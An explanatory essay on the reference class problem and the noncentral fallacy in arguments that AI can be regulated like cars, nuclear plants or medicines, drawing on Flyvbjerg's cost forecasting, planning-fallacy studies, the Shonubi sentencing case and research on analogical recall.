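# Reference class tennis and the noncentral fallacy in arguments that new technologies can be regulated like existing ones

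## The argument that a new technology can be regulated like an old one

People who disagree about how to govern a new technology often argue from an older one. They point out that governments brought cars, aircraft, medicines or nuclear weapons under some sort of control, and conclude that governments will control the new technology too, or that they should apply the same rules to it. Maas points out in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that early debates about nanotechnology drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Most recent examples concern artificial intelligence (AI).

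Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the argument in a July 2023 blog post that dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that he likened large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to cars and nuclear weapons, which had also frightened the public until guardrails made them usable. "We've done it before," Gates wrote, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licenses and drunk-driving laws instead of banning cars.

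Stripped down, the argument has three steps:

1. The new technology belongs to class N.
2. People controlled the members of N by strategy R.
3. So R will control the new technology.

Steps 1 and 2 can both be true and step 3 false, because the argument is inductive. It can only make its conclusion likely, and how likely depends on N and R, which speakers seldom specify. In Gates's case N might be "inventions that changed daily life", "machines that kill people by accident", or "things the public feared too much at first", and these classes have different members with different histories. R is also unclear, because the same passage mentions the personal computer and the internet, and people don't need a license to own a laptop. The only thing all of Gates's examples have in common is that people got through a turbulent period and ended up better off, which is a much looser R than a speed limit.

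### Reassurance and prescription

Gates used the argument to reassure people that societies will cope with this upheaval because they coped with earlier ones. How they cope hardly matters to this version of the argument. Jassem (2026) made a similar point in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, placing AI among the game-changing technologies that have always troubled politicians and regulators.

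Other people use the argument to recommend copying an institution or rule that governs an older technology. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit the company and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted redundant safeguards and careful planning so that "the occasional and inevitable human error" would not lead to disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*).

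Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, uses the comparison prescriptively: corporations may not develop new nuclear weapons or pathogens, so "Why should AI be any different?" But that precedent is a prohibition, and Reich asks only for regulation of AI and accountability when companies do wrong, which is considerably weaker. Accepting the comparison in full would justify more than Reich proposes, so a reader who wants only those measures needs a different comparison.

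The two uses need different evidence. Reassurance is a forecast based on a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to predict how a new case will go. A family planning a new kitchen might use its neighbors' new kitchens as the reference class. If seven of ten neighbors went over budget, the *base rate* of overruns, or their share of the cases in the class, is 70 percent. A family that expects an overrun only because of this rate is taking the *outside view*, predicting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of its own. If it instead goes through the builder's quote line by line, looks at the pipes and decides that the job will come in on budget, it is taking the *inside view*, predicting from the details and causal workings of the case at hand.

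Anyone who uses the past to reassure people about a new technology needs to state which technologies are in the reference class and count the failures as well as the successes. Gates's passage names cars, personal computers and the internet and treats all three as successes. A list of only successes doesn't give a base rate. The forecaster must also say what counts as coping. A technology that came under control after fifty years and many deaths could count as a success or a failure, depending on the definition, and a listener who is worried about AI may well care most about the fifty years before that control.

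The reassuring use also tends to leave out that, in Gates's story, people coped with cars because they wrote traffic laws. The record therefore supports a hopeful forecast for societies that respond, but much less so for societies that take the record as a reason to relax. Gates's later statements fit this reading. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Gates said the chance of a net negative outcome was very high "on the current course and speed". In an essay published that day, Gates complained that there was no plan to ease the entry into the AI era and called on governments to build new institutions before unemployment rises sharply, according to *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026). These views are compatible with everything in the 2023 passage about cars.

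The prescriptive use of a comparison doesn't require the count. It starts with an *analogy*, a comparison that applies a prediction or explanation from a familiar case, the *source*, to a new one, the *target*. A cyclist who expects a motor scooter to lean into bends like a bicycle is reasoning from the bicycle (source) to the scooter (target). The prescriptive use adds a *precedent*, an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide a later case the same way. A twelve-year-old who wants to stay up until ten because an older sister could at that age is citing a precedent. For Robinson, the source is the nuclear plant, the target is the AI lab, and the precedent is the safety practices that the nuclear industry already follows.

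The precedent provides a *regulatory strategy*, a way of controlling a technology, such as licensing, inspection, export control, liability or prohibition. Each strategy works through a *point of control*, a property of the technology that the rule acts on, such as a scarce material, a small number of makers or a detectable test. For example, a ban on selling beer to children acts at the shop counter, so it doesn't stop a teenager from brewing beer at home.

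The prescriptive use requires evidence that the strategy caused the control in the old case and that the new case has something for the strategy to act on. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues in this way. It finds nuclear weapons and AI more different than alike, but identifies one similarity that matters for control, which is that both depend on finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs advanced chips. This doesn't establish that chips are as good a point of control as uranium, but it is a claim about a mechanism, which someone can check.

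Evidence that a new technology will be brought under control does little to show which method to use, and the reverse is also true. If societies had controlled nine of the last ten alarming technologies by nine different methods, that would be reassuring, but it wouldn't be a reason to choose any particular method. Similarly, an engineer's demonstration of exactly why a certain inspection scheme works, and why it would work on AI, would be a good reason to adopt the scheme but almost no reason to expect governments to adopt it in time.

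### One technology, several classes

AI belongs to many classes. Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collected 55 analogies for it, including a brain, a weapon and the new electricity, and noted what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention. Goodman of Rutgers (2024), in *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, a thinkpiece in the journal Critical AI, discusses four that advocates of regulation have proposed: nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and environmental pollution.

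Each of the four comparisons would lead to different rules. If AI is like nuclear weapons, governments decide who may build the most capable systems and send inspectors to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited one such inspecting body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, to the US Senate in May 2023, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. If AI is a consumer product, its makers must meet safety standards and pay when a defect injures a user. If it is like a pharmaceutical, a developer must show a regulator that a system is safe enough before releasing it. If it is like pollution, lawmakers combine several tools, such as emission limits, charges and clean-up duties, to deal with harm to people who never bought the product.

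These rules differ in who runs them as well as in how strict they are. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* observes that choosing an analogy also means choosing who should be in charge. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are mostly arguing for arms control and for putting a small group of security-cleared experts in charge. The comparison with electricity favors innovation and investment in infrastructure, and the one with social media favors content rules and accountability for a few central companies. The essay prefers the comparison with pollution because nobody is likely to be able to identify the victims individually.

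Even a narrow class can contain opposite precedents, so a lawmaker who hears that AI is "like earlier energy technologies" still doesn't know which precedent to follow. An article in The Spectator Australia contrasts how the United States regulated two energy technologies, electricity and nuclear power. The country never created a department for electricity. Regulators dealt with it as an input, industry by industry, and the article argues that this worked better than either no regulation or comprehensive regulation of electricity as a technology would have. For nuclear energy, the country set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to supervise every use, military and civilian. The commission had to promote peaceful nuclear energy while also overseeing weapons research and enforcing safety rules, until the government abolished it in 1974 and split its functions between two bodies.

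In court, the choice of reference class can determine who is liable. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that their users create. Maas explains that if judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If they decide that the same chatbot creates content of its own, the company may be liable for whatever the chatbot produces, including invented facts.

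Goodman concludes that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to any single one. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, had already looked for lessons across international law, in the management of the global commons, bans on certain weapons and drugs, and the outlawing of slavery. Borrowing widely seems sensible, but a lawmaker still has to decide which piece to take from which precedent, and that requires knowing where the argument for regulating a new technology like an old one fails.

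### Three places where the argument can fail

The choice of class is the most visible of them. Gates chose cars and Robinson chose nuclear plants. An important difference between the two is whether society can tolerate learning from accidents. Traffic law grew by trial and error, as crashes led to new rules. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method that makes sense only while the errors stay small. Someone who thinks the first serious AI accident will resemble a car crash has reason to prefer Gates's class, and someone who thinks it could resemble a reactor meltdown has reason to prefer Robinson's, but neither class is evidence about which of them is right.

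People who want a practical lesson from history run into the same trouble. *History's message about regulating AI*, an essay from Brookings, draws on railways and the telegraph to conclude that governments should regulate a technology's effects, as they did with railway rates, worker safety and fair access to the telegraph, and leave the technology itself alone. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Aviation authorities certify the aircraft itself before it carries passengers, so a reader who started from flight could easily reach the opposite conclusion. When each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own, participants call the dispute reference class tennis.

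The argument can also fail at the step from class to member, even when everyone accepts the class. A technology may meet the definition of N but lack the features that typical members have, and overlooking this is the noncentral fallacy. For example, medicines are typical members of the class of risky products that need testing before release. A discussion published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains why testing suits them. It is fairly obvious that a new medicine might hurt the people who take it, and existing science gives testers a rough idea in advance of which dose would be unsafe. With some AI systems, nobody knows beforehand what they can do, so testers don't know which harms to look for. AI may still belong in the class, but the good record of drug testing is weaker evidence about testing AI than about testing another drug.

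Finally, a new technology may belong to the class, and be as dangerous as the other members for similar reasons, but lack something the rule relies on. In an interview with AEI, Bronwyn Howell points out that the maker of a product or a medicine usually has contracts with the firms that handle it next and can constrain how they use it. The developer of an AI model can test it and publish the limits of those tests, but does not necessarily control who uses the model later.

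This can happen even within a class as narrow as AI. Over the past decade, policymakers designed their rules around predictive AI, which scores or sorts cases, such as loan applications. Generative AI, which produces text and images, is also clearly AI, but *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that its training process, outputs and supply chain structure don't fit the assumptions behind those rules. A regulator can ask the maker of a loan-scoring system how often the system rejects good applicants. For a model that writes poems, computer code and medical advice, and that other companies build into their products, the regulator would first have to decide which use to test and which company to ask.

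## When a reference class supports a forecast

Gates's reassurance about AI is a forecast from past cases, and such forecasts do well in some fields. The usual example comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. The team met every Friday afternoon for about a year and produced a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Then, Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, everyone wrote down how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years.

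Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

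Fox's own written estimate had agreed with everyone else's, so he had made two very different forecasts from the same knowledge. The two-year forecast took the inside view. It was extrapolated from the chapters the team had already written, which turned out to be the easy ones, and made no allowance for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later slowed the work. Nobody could have foreseen those particular events, but a forecast based on other teams' records allowed for such delays because those teams had run into troubles of their own.

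Fox's figures came from memory, and Kahneman, who doesn't offer the story as proof, calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen class provides a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is known about the case at hand. Measuring how well this works requires data from many cases.

### Forecasting the cost of roads

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

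1. Find a class of similar past projects. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are truly comparable with the new project.
2. Work out how the outcomes in the class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects, and 80 percent of them went over budget by 32 percent or less. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of an overrun therefore adds an uplift of 32 percent to the estimate, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. If the planner accepts an even chance of an overrun, the uplift is 15 percent. Railways have a worse record, so the corresponding uplifts are 57 and 40 percent.

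The British government began to require these uplifts in 2004, and reviewers soon applied them to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the uplifts for rail, the reviewers calculated that the project would have an even chance of staying within a budget of £357 million and an 80 percent chance of staying within £400 million.

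This procedure keeps much of the inside view, because engineers still estimate the cost of a particular road from its length, bridges and soil. The reference class shows how far off earlier estimates of this kind were, and the uplift corrects the new estimate by the usual error.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, tested the method on 18 road projects. For each project, they calculated uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether those uplifts would have covered its cost. The uplift that should be enough half the time was enough for 9 of the 18, and the uplift that should be enough 80 percent of the time was enough for 14, or 78 percent.

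Arithmetic practically guarantees these results. In any set of 18 different numbers, each of the nine smallest is below the median of the other 17, and each of the nine largest is above it. The check would have given 9 out of 18 even for projects with nothing in common, and the 80 percent result could hardly have come out differently either. The check shows that the calculation is consistent, but not that the class predicts how a new road will turn out.

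A real test of a reference class is to apply budget uplifts from old projects to later ones. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors report that British projects with uplifts have had smaller overruns than projects without them, though they give no figures. They also quote a transport official who said in 2012 that costs were under control and that the uplift had become "too high against the actual delivery". The smaller overruns are encouraging, but a larger budget is also easier to keep to. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) stresses that the method aims to improve the estimate, not to make the project cheaper. Flyvbjerg worries that contractors may spend the extra reserve because it is there. If the official was right that planners had improved, the older projects no longer described the new ones well.

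The most serious weakness is in step 1. The requirements that the class be "broad enough" and "narrow enough" conflict, and Flyvbjerg gives no rule for balancing them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that finding the right class "involves both art and science". Bias can return through this choice. Flyvbjerg found that many bad forecasts come from promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding, and promoters who can choose the class can pick one that favors their project.

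Disputes over the reference class do limited damage to forecasts about roads, because there are many roads and people mostly agree on what a road is. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric project, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the typical minimum for a reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Both problems matter much more when forecasting whether governments will control AI than when forecasting the cost of a motorway.

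### Christmas shopping and student essays

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 Canadian psychology students when they would hand in an honors thesis that was nearly complete. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date. When they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, but these predictions were still off by about 23 days on average, as were their best estimates.

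The online essay *Planning Fallacy* describes later experiments by Buehler and co-workers. In one, some people described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others simply said when they expected to finish, and their average answer was four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so the detailed planning had made the forecasts worse. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, the students correctly answered one day before the deadline.

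The students already had the information they needed, but they didn't connect it to their current essay. In one of the 1994 experiments, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to make that connection.

The past record predicted better than the plan because a student has written many similar essays by the same process. Each time, the student has the same habits, is taking other courses and responds to deadlines in the same way. Whatever delayed the last dozen essays will probably delay the next one, and the student can predict the delay without knowing its cause. The record would be a poorer guide for a student who has just had a baby or is writing a first novel. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, accepted the outside view for cases like the textbook but denied that one exists for the arrival of AI. That argument became important in reference class tennis.

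The students' plans still contained useful information. In the thesis study, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (the maximum is 1). A supervisor could therefore make a good forecast by adding three weeks, roughly the average delay, to each student's predicted date. Flyvbjerg's uplifts work the same way, adding an amount based on past overruns to a project's own estimate.

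### Why a class predicts anything

Forecasters group cases by features that are easy to see. The grouping supports a forecast when cases that share those features also share the causes of the outcome, which are mostly hidden.

Suppose you want to buy a used car and know nothing about gearboxes. You can still ask the owners of cars of the same model and year, and if half of their gearboxes failed early, you have good reason to worry. The model and year predict the failure because the factory put the same gearbox in all of those cars. The failure rate among other red cars would be little help, because paint has nothing to do with gearboxes. And if your car was built after the factory switched to a better gearbox, the failure rate among older cars of the same model would be misleading, even though the cars look identical.

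Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, so that knowing it gives some information about the outcome. A green traffic light is relevant to whether a driver can safely cross, but the color of the car in front is not. A forecaster can use such a correlation without understanding it. But the correlation lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and the forecaster needs some idea of what those conditions are to tell whether they have changed.

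In 1993 the Hong Kong government introduced a new way of estimating the contingencies in a project's budget, and the accuracy of forecasts seemed to shift. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors therefore left projects that had started earlier out of their Hong Kong study. Those projects were also large roads in the same city, built for the same department, and a forecaster who looked only at the finished roads would have had no reason to exclude them. Flyvbjerg's team needed inside knowledge of how officials made the estimates to build a good reference class for the outside view.

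The same check applies to a class such as "technologies that frightened the public". Fear may well affect whether governments act, since frightened voters press for laws, but it has much less to do with whether the laws work. A technology that needs a rare metal is easier to regulate than one that anybody can build in a garage, yet people can be equally afraid of both.

### One case, many classes

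Even a forecaster who uses only relevant features can arrive at several different forecasts. The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every thing has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes. An outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the *reference class problem*.

Franklin quotes an imaginary example in which Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Ninety-nine percent of Texans are millionaires, but only 1 percent of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. How likely is Jones to be a millionaire?

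Suppose 99 percent of 20 million Texans are millionaires, but only 1 percent of 100,000 philosophers are. Probability theory doesn't settle how likely Jones, a Texan philosopher, is to be a millionaire. If there are 1,000 Texan philosophers, they could all be among the 200,000 Texans who aren't millionaires, or they could be exactly the 1,000 philosophers who are. The two percentages are therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 100 percent for someone like Jones.

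Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This doesn't help with Jones, because the narrow class has no statistics. The rule can also fail when there are plenty of statistics. One forecaster might narrow "Texans" to Texans over sixty and another to Texans with a degree. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. If the forecasters keep adding features until they have included everything they know about Jones, they end up with a class that contains only him.

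In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probabilities as frequencies and those that treat them as degrees of belief. His partial solution was to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that Jones is rich given that Jones is a Texan can then differ from the chance given that Jones is a philosopher without contradiction. But Hájek conceded that someone who must act still has to decide which probability to use.

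The problem has come back with computer systems that score people for risk. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a score can be right on average within each of several groups and still not mean the same thing for individuals, because each person belongs to many groups at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions together. They argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small for such systems but can't solve it for a single individual. The same limit applies to a forecast about one new technology, because it is also a single case.

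### The other couriers

In *United States v. Shonubi*, the length of a prison sentence depended on the choice of reference class. On December 10, 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him for that trip. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal sentencing rules also counted the heroin from those trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried.

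Weinstein first assumed that Shonubi had carried 427.4 grams of heroin on each of his eight trips, as he had on the last. The total of 3,419.2 grams raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein imposed 151. An appeals court rejected the multiplication and returned the case. Weinstein then obtained records on 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport during the same period, and heard from several experts. The appeals court's second opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*, by Newman (1997), sets out the competing estimates.

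| Who made the estimate | Assumption about the earlier trips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weinstein, first sentencing | Same amount as on the last trip | 3,419.2 g on eight trips |
| Government's expert | Random draws from the 117 couriers | 75 percent chance of more than 2,712.6 g on the seven earlier trips |
| Experts appointed by the court | Couriers start small and carry more with practice | 1,930 g or 1,479 g on eight trips, depending on how fast they learn |
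| Weinstein, second sentencing | Smaller and less certain amounts on earlier trips | 2,110 g on eight trips |

The government's expert and the court's experts used the same 117 records but disagreed widely, because the records didn't show how a courier's load changes from trip to trip. Weinstein also asked the district's other judges to rate possible patterns from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely). On average, they gave 2.4 to couriers starting small and 4.3 to couriers carrying nearly as much as they can from the beginning. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, after an increase for obstruction of justice, again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

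In January 1997 the appeals court threw out this sentence too. The court required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had carried, such as drug records or admissions, and the records of 117 other people didn't qualify. The new sentence had to be based on the 427.4 grams alone.

Yet the 427.4 grams were also an estimate. A chemist had weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman gave several reasons for treating this estimate differently, including that Shonubi hadn't objected to it and that the balloons were evidence of Shonubi's own conduct. The statistician Michael Finkelstein, the defense's expert, gave a reason that also applies outside the courtroom. The chemist had picked the four balloons at random, so there was no reason to expect them to differ from the rest. But the 117 couriers weren't a random sample. They were in the records because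 officers had caught them, whereas Shonubi had got through seven times. If officers catch heavy loads more often than light ones, the average of the 117 is too high for a courier who got through.

### Rules for choosing the class

Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Franklin asks why the court should compare him with Nigerian drug couriers instead of with other toll collectors, who presumably carry no heroin. Toll collectors are obviously the wrong class, but a court needs a reason to reject them that also works in less obvious cases.

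Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, compares choosing a reference class to fitting a line to data. On a graph of students' grades against the hours they study, a straight line misses some of the points. A very wavy curve can pass close to every point, but it predicts the next students' grades badly because it also fits accidents, such as one student's bad night before an exam. Cheng argues that a class that is too broad is like a line that is too simple, because it ignores useful differences, and that a class that is too narrow is like the wavy curve, because it reflects accidents in the past cases.

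Cheng's proposal can use a statistical formula that balances fit against complexity, such as the Akaike Information Criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln *L*. Here *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. Splitting a class in two means estimating two averages instead of one, which raises *k* by 1 and adds 2 to the score. The split is worthwhile only if the better fit lowers the score by more than 2.

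In a lawsuit, each side proposes a reference class, and the court only has to decide which of the two is better. Cheng doesn't promise to find the best class, which nobody knows how to do in general.

Franklin thinks there is a simpler way to choose the class. The forecaster finds the features that correlate with the outcome, drops the redundant ones, and uses the cases that share all the rest. For Shonubi, the relevant features are being Nigerian, being a drug courier, using that airport and traveling in that period. Toll collecting is irrelevant because there is no reason to think it affects how much heroin a courier carries. If too few cases share all the relevant features, the forecaster has to combine wider classes. When those classes conflict, as they do for Jones, Franklin says the problem is unsolved.

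Both proposals work best with a lot of data. An appraiser with hundreds of house sales can measure whether a second bathroom affects the price. The history of technology has far fewer cases, so anyone trying to measure which features make a technology controllable quickly runs out of examples.

### Five technologies or eight

A simple formula shows how much this matters. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success in the next case after *k* successes in *n* cases as

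(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that all the cases come from the same process and that, before seeing any of them, the forecaster considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so with no cases it gives a probability of 1/2.

Suppose an optimist lists cars, aircraft, medicines, electricity and nuclear power, and counts all five as successfully controlled. Then *k* and *n* are both 5, and the estimated chance that people will control the next technology is 6/7, or about 86 percent. A critic adds asbestos, leaded gasoline and cigarettes, which harmed people for decades before governments restricted them, and counts all three as failures. Now *k* is 5 and *n* is 8, so the estimate falls to 6/10, or 60 percent. The estimated chance of failure rises from 14 to 40 percent, although neither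 person has learned anything about the new technology.

If decades of avoidable deaths count as a failure, then cars arguably failed too, and the critic's estimate drops to 5/10. The optimist can reply that governments eventually restricted all three of the critic's examples, which makes all eight technologies successes and raises the estimate to 9/10. The same eight technologies therefore give an estimate of 50 or 90 percent, depending on what counts as control.

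Three extra cases would make little difference to the estimate from Flyvbjerg's roads. About 138 of the 172 roads had overruns of 32 percent or less, so the rule gives 139/174, or 80 percent. Adding three roads with larger overruns would lower that to 139/177, or 79 percent.

Even if everyone accepted the optimist's list, it would support only a weak conclusion. Under the rule's assumptions, five successes in five cases still leave a one-in-twenty chance that the true success rate is below 61 percent. Adding bicycles, refrigerators and ballpoint pens would raise the estimate, but mostly by counting things that were never hard to control. The optimist would also be choosing these cases from memory, and the examples that come to mind most easily are not a random sample.

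## How people choose a comparison and what it does to their judgment

Nearly everyone who compares a new technology with an old one picks the old one from memory. Psychologists have found, mostly in studies using stories and puzzles, that a new situation tends to remind people of cases that look like it, even when they know of others that work more like it.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes two kinds of similarity between situations. Surface similarity is a likeness between the people and objects in them. Structural similarity is a likeness in how those people and objects act on each other, especially in what causes what. Milk is like water in both ways. Heat is like water only in structure, because it flows from hot things to cold ones much as water flows downhill. A gleaming glass tabletop is like water only in appearance.

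Suppose an official worries about a company publishing a powerful AI program that anyone can copy. The official will probably compare the program to other software first. Its release also resembles the introduction of rabbits to Australia, where the animals multiplied on their own and nobody could remove them all. That comparison may be more useful for this worry, but it is unlikely to come to mind because rabbits and software look nothing alike.

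Once people have a source in mind, they match its roles to those in the new case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general agreement that people line up the relations in the two cases and pair objects that play the same part. In the example, the company corresponds to the settlers who released the rabbits, and each copy of the program corresponds to a rabbit. People can do this quite well, but only with a case they have remembered.

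### The hawk and the hunter

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) measured the gap between the cases people remember and the cases they consider useful. Students read 32 short stories. About a week later they read new stories and wrote down any of the old ones that came to mind.

In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because the arrows have no feathers. Karla gives the hunter some of hers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Some students later read a story with the same plot but different characters. A country attacks its small neighbor Zerdia, which makes clever computers, with badly aimed missiles. Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises never to attack again. Other students read a story with similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives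 feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise of safety, and the sportsman then kills her with a bolt that carries her feathers.

In the second experiment, 36 students did the memory task. Another 20 people saw the stories in pairs and rated from 1 to 5 how "sound" each match was, meaning how well they could predict the second story from the first. All the pairs shared some individual events, such as an attack.

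| What the new story shared with the original | Originals recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Matching characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, while a matching plot raised it by only three, which could easily be chance. The plot made a large difference to soundness, but the characters made hardly any. Across all 80 pairs, the correlation between soundness and recall was 0.008, so how readily a story came to mind did not predict how useful people would find it.

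In a further experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their plots, so they had noticed and stored the plots when they first read the stories. Gentner and colleagues also tested whether familiar characters remind people of a story by suggesting a familiar plot. They wrote stories that shared characters with the originals but had different events and a different plot. Students still recalled 17 percent of the originals from these, compared with 7 percent from stories that shared only the plot and its events.

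The size of the gap varies between studies. In the first experiment, with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stories with the same plot prompted recall 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for stories with the same characters. Holyoak and Koh, whose work the 1993 paper reviews, found that surface and structure had about equal influence on whether people thought of an earlier problem. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) still concluded that surface similarities, such as characters and settings, seem to drive most remindings.

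People often miss a useful comparison until they get a hint. Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumor without killing the healthy flesh around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumor from different directions. About 10 percent of people normally find it. About 30 percent did after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, and about 75 percent did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Most of the people who failed without the hint had the solution in memory but didn't think to use it.

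Expertise helps mainly in rejecting a poor comparison after it has come to mind. In a study by Novick, expert mathematicians often began with a problem that only looked similar, as novices did, but they were quicker to reject it. Someone who knows both reactors and AI might likewise quickly drop a poor comparison between them. Few people in debates about AI know both fields that well.

### Vivid and recent cases

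People also remember unusual cases more easily than ordinary ones. In the experiments in *The least likely of times* (2005), some participants recalled an instance of a kind of event, and others recalled an instance they knew was untypical. Both groups recalled equally untypical instances, but only the people who hadn't been thinking about typicality made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a similar future event. The others apparently took into account that their example was unusual.

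These were forecasts of feelings, so applying the result to technology takes some guesswork, but the same thing could plausibly happen with nuclear power. The word "reactor" reminds many people of Chernobyl, and hardly anyone remembers an ordinary day at a plant. A person who notices this can still learn from Chernobyl without treating it as the usual outcome.

The wording of a question also affects people's judgment. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) models how people estimate chances by recalling similar experiences. The model explains why people overestimate the chance of an unlikely event when a question mentions it and neglect the event otherwise. If the model is right, voters would give a higher estimate when asked whether AI could cause "another Chernobyl" than when asked whether it could cause a serious accident, even though another Chernobyl would be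 a serious accident.

People are also more likely to choose recent events as comparisons. According to *Washington Deterred*, a study of American policy in Vietnam, the Korean War was still fresh in the minds of officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) summarizes work by the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits. A forecaster who works this way never faces the reference class problem, because they consider only one class.

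### From an invented crisis to Vietnam

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether an uninformative reminder of the past can change a decision. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position.

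Gilovich then gave 42 political science students a description of an invented international crisis and asked what should be done. Each description contained irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam, and these details influenced the students' recommendations. If officials discuss a crisis in a building named after Winston Churchill, the name may remind them of Hitler, but it doesn't make the foreign leader in question any more likely to keep invading countries.

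The experiment was small, and the students weren't making decisions about a real war. But the experimenter chose the reminders, and the students had no policy of their own to promote, so the effect is hard to explain as a search for convenient arguments.

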